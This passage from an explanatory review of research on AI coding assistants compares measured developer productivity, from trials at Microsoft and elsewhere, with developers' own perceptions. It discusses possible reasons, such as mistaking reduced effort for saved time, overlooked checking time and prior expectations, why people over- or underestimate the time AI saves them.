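This is the opposite of the result in the sessions, where Copilot use was associated with lower workload. Developers may have turned to AI for their harder tasks, which would raise the effort ratings even if AI made those tasks easier. The researchers consider this less likely because participants said they used AI mainly for routine work. They suspect that checking AI output and switching between tools added effort. They did not randomly assign AI use for the everyday tasks or measure what participants produced, so they cannot determine which explanation is correct.

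### Adding a feature to a Java program

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, gave developers a longer task. Between October 2024 and January 2025, volunteers worked remotely on a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, they added a search feature and submitted 39 working solutions written with AI and 37 written without it. In the second phase, 75 other people extended some of these solutions without using AI. About 95% of all participants were professional developers.

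AI users in the first phase could choose their tools. Twenty-one reported using Copilot, 13 ChatGPT and nine Cursor, so the results cover chat as well as code completion.

Afterwards, participants rated ten statements from 1 to 5, such as "I was a productive programmer while completing the task". Others covered focus, frustration, enjoyment, code quality and time spent searching for information. The researchers reversed the ratings for the two negative statements and averaged all ten into a score for perceived productivity. None of the statements mentions AI, so the researchers could compare the answers of people who worked with and without it. Like other agreement scales, however, the score cannot be used to calculate a perception gap.

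| Comparison | Completion time | Perceived productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: everyone with AI against everyone without it | Median 31% shorter with AI (p = 0.003) | Similar |
| Phase 1: estimate for habitual AI users | About 60% shorter with AI | 1.7 standard deviations higher with AI |
| Phase 2: extending code written with AI against code written without it | Median 136 against 173 minutes (p = 0.56) | Mean 3.95 against 4.06 (p = 0.37) |

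In the first phase, time and perceived productivity are consistent for the 16 habitual AI users in the AI group. The AI group as a whole differed clearly in time but not obviously in the scores, although AI users had the six highest scores. The estimates for habitual users depend on a model that assumes the effect of AI changes steadily in one direction as people use it more. The 60% figure is approximate, and the paper also gives 55.9% and 59.6%.

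Neither comparison in the first phase is a randomised test of AI. To join the AI group, volunteers had to describe themselves as habitual users and have a favourable opinion of AI tools. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that such people may rate their productivity more highly because they believe in the tools. The AI group also had more Java beginners. The model for habitual users adjusts for this difference, but the simple comparison of medians does not.

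Some of the completion times are participants' recollections. Nearly half the participants took breaks or spread the work over several sittings, which made their automatic timestamps unusable. The researchers emailed these people for estimates to the nearest half hour and used the 67 replies in place of the recorded times. They also excluded 11 completion times longer than 16 hours. As in the ANZ Bank trial, enthusiasm for AI could have influenced the times people reported.

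Many people also dropped out. Of the 118 volunteers invited to work with AI, 38 submitted a working solution, as did 38 of the 106 invited to work without it. Most of the others never started. Roughly 55% of those who started in each group finished, so there is no sign that AI changed the completion rate.

### Extending code that someone else wrote with AI

In the second phase, a randomised trial, Borg and colleagues asked a different question, whether AI-assisted code is harder for the next developer to work with. They randomly assigned each participant to extend code that an earlier participant had written either with or without AI. Nobody used AI in this phase.

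Neither completion time nor perceived productivity differed significantly between the groups, but both results are imprecise. The researchers had planned for 128 participants in this phase and got 75, enough to detect only fairly large effects reliably. The confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes shorter to 38 minutes longer with AI-assisted code. In this sample, people extending AI-assisted code were somewhat faster but felt slightly less productive.

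The published comparison is between groups, so it does not show whether individuals who finished sooner also felt more productive. One participant who finished in under half an hour did have one of the highest scores, and two who took 12 and 13 hours had the lowest, 2.7. But another who scored 2.7 took 134 minutes, faster than most.

Participants also decided when their code was good enough. Some did the minimum needed to pass the tests, while others spent hours improving the program. The participant who took 13 hours reported being "much more satisfied" after restructuring the code. Completion time therefore reflects people's standards as well as their speed, and a developer could reasonably feel productive after choosing to do extra work.

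### Beliefs and activity logs at Microsoft

Butler and colleagues ran their *Dear Diary* trial at Microsoft in summer 2023, when many of the company's engineers had not yet tried Copilot. They randomly divided some of these engineers into a group that received access for three weeks and a group that agreed to avoid AI coding tools. The final analysis included 35 people with new access, 29 without it, and 42 existing users who continued using it.

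Copilot improved people's opinions of AI coding tools. Average agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51, and agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61. Trust in the tools did not change significantly. These are comparisons over time, so answers can change for other reasons. For example, agreement with "I possess a unique set of technical skills" rose by about a quarter of a point both with and without Copilot, though the increases for usefulness and liking were two to four times as large.

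Before the trial, 86% of experienced users called AI tools useful, compared with 44% of other engineers. This difference could exist because people who expected to benefit tried Copilot first, but the trial makes it more likely that using the tool also improves people's opinion of it.

The activity logs, however, showed no significant change in any of the six measures. For each measure, the researchers compared how much the two randomised groups changed from the six weeks before the trial to the three weeks during it. Engineers with Copilot gained 0.1 pull requests relative to the others (p = 0.9) and spent 21 fewer minutes in their development tools (p = 0.6).

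This is weak evidence that Copilot had no effect on output. A quarter of the group with access never used AI tools, and a quarter of the group without access tried them. The researchers excluded these people from the final sample, which left fewer participants and may have made the groups less comparable. Many engineers also did little coding during the three weeks because of planning, holidays or support duties. People who could use AI mentioned it in their diaries on only 56% of days.

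Engineers who thought more highly of Copilot may have been right, because they rated its usefulness and their enjoyment, and either could increase without a rise in the number of pull requests. In their comments, they described less repetitive typing, fewer web searches and more willingness to write tests and documentation. The diaries also included a daily productivity rating from 1 to 5, which would have been closer to what the logs measured, but the paper does not compare these ratings between the groups.

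In the trial, 84% of the themes that the researchers identified in comments were positive changes in how developers worked. This is often cited as 84% of developers, but one person could mention several themes. The trial also collected more than 90 comments but had only 35 new users in its final sample, so many comments came from people who had used Copilot before or whom the researchers later excluded.

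### Why pull requests measure something else

Cui and colleagues found a 26% increase in weekly pull requests in experiments that lasted two to eight months and included far more developers than *Dear Diary*. Like the Microsoft logs, this figure is based on output counted over a set period. In field experiments like these, developers and their managers still decide what to work on, whereas in fixed-task experiments everyone does the same work and researchers measure how long it takes.

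A simple formula shows how far the rest of a developer's work dilutes a saving in coding time. Suppose coding takes up a share *c* of the time needed for each pull request, and a tool reduces coding time by a share *s*. If developers spend the time they save on more work of the same kind, then:

*increase in output = 1 ÷ (1 − c × s) − 1*

Before the SAP study, participants estimated that they spent 29% of their week writing code. At that share, the 55.8% time saving in the 2022 Copilot trial would raise output by 19%. If Copilot also saved 55.8% of the time spent debugging and running tests, another 24% of the week, output would rise by 42%. The 26% lies between these figures, so both results could be right.

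Developers may use the time they save to review colleagues' code more carefully, take on larger changes or finish earlier, rather than to open more pull requests. The number of pull requests would then understate the benefit. It would overstate the benefit if developers split their work into smaller pieces. Cui and colleagues argue that the size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company, but they did not hold it fixed.

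The 26% also applies only to developers who accepted the offer of Copilot. In the first two weeks of the Microsoft experiment, 8.5% of those offered the tool signed up, and reminders five months later raised this to 42.5%. To estimate the effect of using Copilot, the researchers essentially divided the effect of the offer by how much the offer raised the share of developers using it. If an offer raised a group's average output by 10% and the share of users by 40 percentage points, the estimated effect on those users would be 25%. This method preserves the random assignment but magnifies chance variation.

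The number of completed pull requests varied a good deal, because most developers complete none in a typical week. Developers at Microsoft completed at least one in only 37% of weeks, and those at Accenture in 13%. Cui and colleagues note in the journal version of the study that the results differed between the companies. An experiment with a fixed task can get a useful result from every participant within an hour or two, so it can detect an effect with a much smaller sample.

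A developer might correctly judge that Copilot saved them half an hour on a task without knowing whether they completed more pull requests that month. To test perceptions against a field experiment that counts pull requests, researchers would need to ask developers how much more work they had completed.

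## Why people misjudge the time AI saves them

Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their time saving by 39 percentage points, while the freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial apparently underestimated theirs. People may make such errors because they mistake less effort for less time, forget the time they spent checking AI output or waiting for it, or repeat what they expected beforehand. They may also understand the question differently from the researchers. Some of these explanations apply only to overestimates, and some involve effects too small to account for the measured errors.

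### Predictions about simple tasks

Two papers from May 2026, by largely the same team, tested how well people predict the time AI saves. They used simple cognitive tasks, not programming, and a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 401 people predicted how long tasks would take and 836 people did them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* describes three studies with 2,691 participants. In the second study, 600 people likewise predicted how long tasks would take and 1,001 did them.

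Both papers used 24 tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist, summarising an article and finding a spelling mistake. Most people could finish each one within five minutes without help. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or with the chat assistant, timed them without showing a clock, and excluded wrong or careless answers. The measured saving for the smaller sample below is calculated from the paper's other estimates.

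| | 1,237 participants | 1,601 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted saving from AI | 68.5 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured saving from AI | About 8 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Error in predicted time with AI | 58 seconds too short | 43 seconds too short |
| Error in predicted time alone | 3 seconds too long | 5 seconds too long |

Neither measured saving was statistically significant. In the larger sample, people predicted a time saving of 56%, but the measured saving was 8%, a perception gap of 48 percentage points. METR's developers had a similar gap of 43 points between their forecasts and the measured result, but the tasks were so different that the similarity may be a coincidence.

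People predicted their unaided times accurately on average, so nearly all of the error came from misjudging their times with AI. In the larger sample, they expected a task to take 43.3 seconds with AI, but it took 86.2. Writing prompts alone took 48.7 seconds, longer than they had expected for the whole task. Code completion usually needs no separate prompt, so programmers who use it have less prompting time to overlook.

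The two papers appear to describe mostly separate data, since the sample sizes and some of the tasks differ. For example, one task called for ten Olympic medalists in one paper and five in the other. Participants pasted the instructions straight into the chat for 18.5% of prompts in the smaller sample and 41% in the larger one. The second result therefore supports the first but does not independently confirm it, because the same team used nearly the same method.

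The experiment's set-up probably made AI look slower than it would be in ordinary use. In the larger sample, everyone in the AI group had to send at least one prompt, even for tasks as simple as adding 27 and 56. On the easy tasks, people took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without it. On the harder tasks in the smaller sample, AI saved 26 seconds. Writing a prompt takes up a much larger share of a one-minute task than of an hour's programming, so the 48-point gap may not apply to longer work.

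In the larger sample, just over half of the people who made predictions also did tasks, but the researchers compared only group averages, so the results do not show whether any one person judged wrongly. The results also concern forecasts, whereas METR's 39-point gap comes from estimates that developers made afterwards. The forecasters mostly misjudged how long tasks would take with AI, while METR's developers knew that time and misjudged how long they would have needed without it.

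### Effort mistaken for time

AI made the tasks feel easier. Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7 on a short version of the NASA-TLX. With AI, the average fell from 2.36 to 1.74 in the larger sample and by almost the same amount in the smaller one. In the smaller sample, AI significantly reduced reported workload on 15 of the 24 tasks but significantly reduced completion time on only three.

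Yu and colleagues suggest that people confuse saving effort with saving time. Because effort is easier to judge, people may base their estimates of time saved on how much easier a task felt. Suppose a task takes an hour with or without AI but feels a third easier with it. Someone who goes by effort might say that AI saved 20 minutes.

Neither paper tested this explanation directly, and the details fit it only partly. People did not have to do the tasks before making predictions, so many could not have based their answers on how those tasks felt, although they might have remembered how easy AI had made other work. The errors in time and effort also occurred in different conditions, when they should have appeared together if people had simply converted expected effort into expected time. People expected working alone to take more effort than it did (2.66 against 2.36), yet they predicted its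 time correctly. They predicted the effort of working with AI almost exactly (1.76 against 1.74) but expected it to take only half as long as it did.

People who disliked thinking hard predicted larger time savings from AI, which does fit. But nobody measured how long these people took, and they may really have had more to gain.

The third study in *The efficiency-gain illusion* comes closer to a test because it examined what people believed after using AI. The researchers randomly assigned most of its 592 participants to do two tasks either alone or with AI, then let them choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI for the later tasks took about 7 seconds longer. A few minutes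 of experience therefore made people slightly more optimistic about the time AI saves. But their opinions about effort did not change significantly, which does not fit well with the idea that they changed their minds about time because AI made the tasks feel easier.

When participants could choose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who did not (2.11 against 1.99 in the first study). They may have turned to AI when they found a task hard, as the SAP developers who kept diaries may also have done. Only the study that assigned AI at random gives a fair comparison of effort.

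The explanation also has to hold for programmers. It would account for why participants in the 2022 study by Vaithilingam and colleagues preferred Copilot even though they did not finish faster, but people can like a tool without believing that it saves time. Researchers could test the explanation directly by asking programmers to rate their effort and estimate their time after each task, with and without AI. If it is right, the programmers whose effort AI reduced most should overestimate their time savings most, even when their measured savings are equal.

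Mistaking effort for time could also lead programmers to underestimate the time they save. If a tool halves the time but replaces easy typing with demanding checks, the work may feel almost as hard as before, and the programmer may report only a small saving. This probably doesn't fully explain the underestimate in the 2022 Copilot trial, because people who had never used the tool gave the same average estimate as those who had.

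### Time spent checking suggestions

Some of the time that AI adds to programming is easy to overlook because it comes in very short pieces. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, recorded 21 programmers at Microsoft using the August 2022 version of Copilot, which offered only code completion. Each programmer had 20 minutes for one task, such as analysing data, writing tests or adding a function to existing code. Straight afterwards, the programmers watched their recordings and labelled what they had been doing at each moment, choosing from 12 activities. These labels distinguish thinking about a suggestion from thinking about what to write next, which usage logs cannot do.

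| Activity | Share of session time |
|---|---|
| Checking suggestions | 22.4% |
| Writing new code | 14.1% |
| Waiting for suggestions | 4.2% |
| All activities specific to Copilot | 51.5% |

Checking and editing suggestions took 34.3% of the time, or about four minutes of an average 12.2-minute session. Copilot displayed around 49 suggestions per person, and checking each one took 3 to 4 seconds on average. A programmer might well remember a whole function appearing and forget dozens of these short pauses.

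Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before reading it properly, either to see it with the editor's colour coding or to find out what Copilot would suggest next. They spent an average of 3.3 seconds on each of these suggestions before accepting it, or 15.2 seconds including the checking they did afterwards. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

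After the tasks in Mozannar and colleagues' study, 17 of the 21 participants agreed that Copilot had helped them finish faster. They may have been right, but the study can't confirm it because nobody did the tasks without Copilot. Participants spent a good deal of time on checking, scattered through the tasks, but they weren't asked to estimate how much, so the study doesn't show whether they forgot any of it.

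### Body measurements and self-ratings

If AI changes what programming feels like, people may become worse at judging how well they have done. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) investigated this with 60 computer science students in Bari and Copenhagen in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*. In a crossover design, each student spent 20 minutes on each of two small Java programs, one with ChatGPT beside the editor and the other without AI. Sensors recorded brain activity and eye movements and, in Bari only, heart rate and skin conductance. After each task, the students filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, and the researchers later scored how much of each program was correct.

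The experiment has no result for time, because every student used the full 20 minutes and no program ran successfully against the researchers' tests. The students did not estimate a time saving either. The researchers could only compare how demanding or successful the work had felt with how well it had gone.

The body measurements weakly suggested that students used less mental effort with AI. The ratio of theta to alpha brain waves, which tends to rise with mental effort, was lower with ChatGPT in the first task but not in the second. In the second task, students blinked more often with ChatGPT, which can also mean that a visual task is less demanding. The other eight measurements showed no significant difference. AI use and task order together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the brain-wave ratio, compared with about 22% for differences between people.

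Most self-ratings were related to scores in much the same way with and without AI. Students who rated their own performance highly were more likely to score high, and those who reported a lot of effort were less likely to. Neither relationship changed significantly when they used ChatGPT. Of the six workload ratings, only physical demand was related to scores differently with AI. Students who found the work physically demanding had much lower odds of a high score without AI, but there was no such relationship with AI. It is hard to see why physical demand would matter so much in a task students did sitting at a keyboard.

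In a study by Burelli and colleagues, developers who rated themselves highly had an estimated 3.1 times the odds of a high score when working without AI, but only about 1.4 times the odds when working with it. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079), but the data are also compatible with self-ratings being much less informative when people use AI. The data therefore can't establish the researchers' conclusion that developers can still judge their own performance and effort accurately when they use AI.

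The researchers also present their result as a refinement of METR's finding, because the mismatch occurred in only one of the six ratings. But METR's developers misjudged a comparison between two conditions, and none of the NASA-TLX ratings requires such a comparison. A student can know that a program is poor and still not know how long it would have taken without ChatGPT.

### Costs that come after the task

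A time estimate made at the end of a task also leaves out any work the programmer will have to do later. This matters if AI users finish with a weaker understanding of their code, as they did in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), an experiment on learning a new library. According to Anthropic, the developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and then averaged 50% on a quiz, compared with 67% for those without AI. The 17% drop mentioned in *When the Scaffold Stays On* is a difference of 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's average about a quarter lower than the other group's.

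The largest difference was on questions about debugging. According to the abstract of *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, participants who left all the coding to the assistant worked somewhat faster but learned less. They could correctly report that AI had saved them time on the task, then lose some of that time when the code needed repairs.

Burelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which novices with unrestricted AI built a program as productively as a group that used AI with guidance. When both groups then had to maintain their programs without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the guided group. People who can still use AI for maintenance may have less difficulty.

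When AI creates extra work later in a project, people can overestimate how much it helps the project as a whole. That later work can't explain the gap METR found between developers' estimates and the measured times, because both covered the same tasks.

### Prior expectations

People may also report roughly what they believed before they started. A simple formula shows how this would work. Suppose someone's estimate is a weighted average of the saving they expected and the true saving, where *w* is the weight on the expectation, from 0 to 1:

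*estimate = w × expected saving + (1 − w) × true saving*

Subtracting the true saving from both sides gives the perception gap:

*perception gap = w × (expected saving − true saving)*

The gap is positive when AI saves less time than people expected and negative when it saves more. This explanation therefore accounts for both overestimates and underestimates without assuming anything about how the work felt.

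METR's developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time but took 19% longer with it, a difference of 43 points. After weeks of experience, they still estimated a 20% saving. Their estimate had moved only 4 of those 43 points towards the measured result, so *w*, the weight of the original expectation in the later estimate, is about 0.9. In the 2022 Copilot trial, the groups with and without Copilot both estimated a 35% saving. The estimate from the group without it can stand in for what users would have expected, which makes *w* equal to 1. On these figures, people in both trials learned very little from using the tool about how it affected their time.

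The formula fits well, but this is a weak test because some value of *w* will fit any estimate between the expectation and the true saving. The formula also does not explain where the expectation came from. In the speedup experiments, some participants predicted how long a task would take with help from another, "highly intelligent" participant instead of AI. In the larger sample, the expected saving was only 11 seconds with that person's help, compared with 56 seconds with AI, so the high expectations for AI did not come just from optimism about help of any kind.

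In the smaller sample, how often people used AI was not associated with how much time they expected it to save. This counts against the idea that regular use is enough to correct people's expectations, although regular users may have good reason to expect larger savings if they benefit more from AI.

Researchers could test whether expectations affect people's estimates of the time AI saves them. They could tell one randomly chosen group that AI had saved earlier participants a lot of time and another that it had saved them none, then give everyone the same tool and task. If expectations do affect the estimates, the two groups' estimates should differ even when their measured times are the same.

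### Waiting time

People who forget the time they spent waiting for AI would overestimate how much time it saved them. Forgetting this time could explain an underestimate only if they also overlooked even more of the time they would spend on web searches without AI.

The time people spend waiting for the AI to respond is too short to explain the largest errors. The chat assistant in the smaller speedup sample took an average of 2.9 seconds to answer, while people's predictions were 58 seconds too short. The programmers using Copilot in 2022 waited about half a minute in a 12-minute session.

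Developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them 20% of their time. Forgetting the time they spent waiting for AI and reviewing its output would not be enough to explain this error. When developers could use AI, they spent 4% of their time waiting for it, which is about 5 minutes if a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. A developer who forgot all 5 would still notice a slowdown of 14%. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took another 9%, and forgetting that as well would bring the remembered time down to about 104 minutes, so AI would seem to have made almost no difference. The developers' own time reports also agreed closely with the recordings, so there is no sign that they forgot this time at all.

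How people remember waiting may matter more with coding agents, because agents can run for many minutes. In METR's second trial, some developers did other work while an agent ran and then had trouble saying how long a task had taken. They could overestimate or underestimate the time, depending on whether they counted the other work as part of the task.

### Ambiguous questions

An estimate can also seem wrong because the question leaves room for confusion between time saved and output per hour. This confusion can produce both overestimates and underestimates, but it can't turn a slowdown into a saving, because a tool that makes people slower also lowers their output per hour.

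Unit confusion therefore cannot explain METR's result. It also cannot fully explain the underestimate in the 2022 Copilot trial, where the average answer is below the measured saving in both units. In the speedup experiments, participants predicted a separate time for each way of working, so they were unlikely to confuse the units.

People may also interpret a question about time saved differently from researchers. A developer who used AI to add extra tests might say that it saved time, meaning that the program and tests together would have taken longer by hand, even though the measured time for the task went up. Someone else might finish early with AI but report a small saving because the code still needs tidying. Both answers would be reasonable but would count as errors when compared with the measured times. To separate them from real misjudgements, researchers could ask how long the same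 finished program would have taken without AI, and ask separately what people had added or left undone because they had it.
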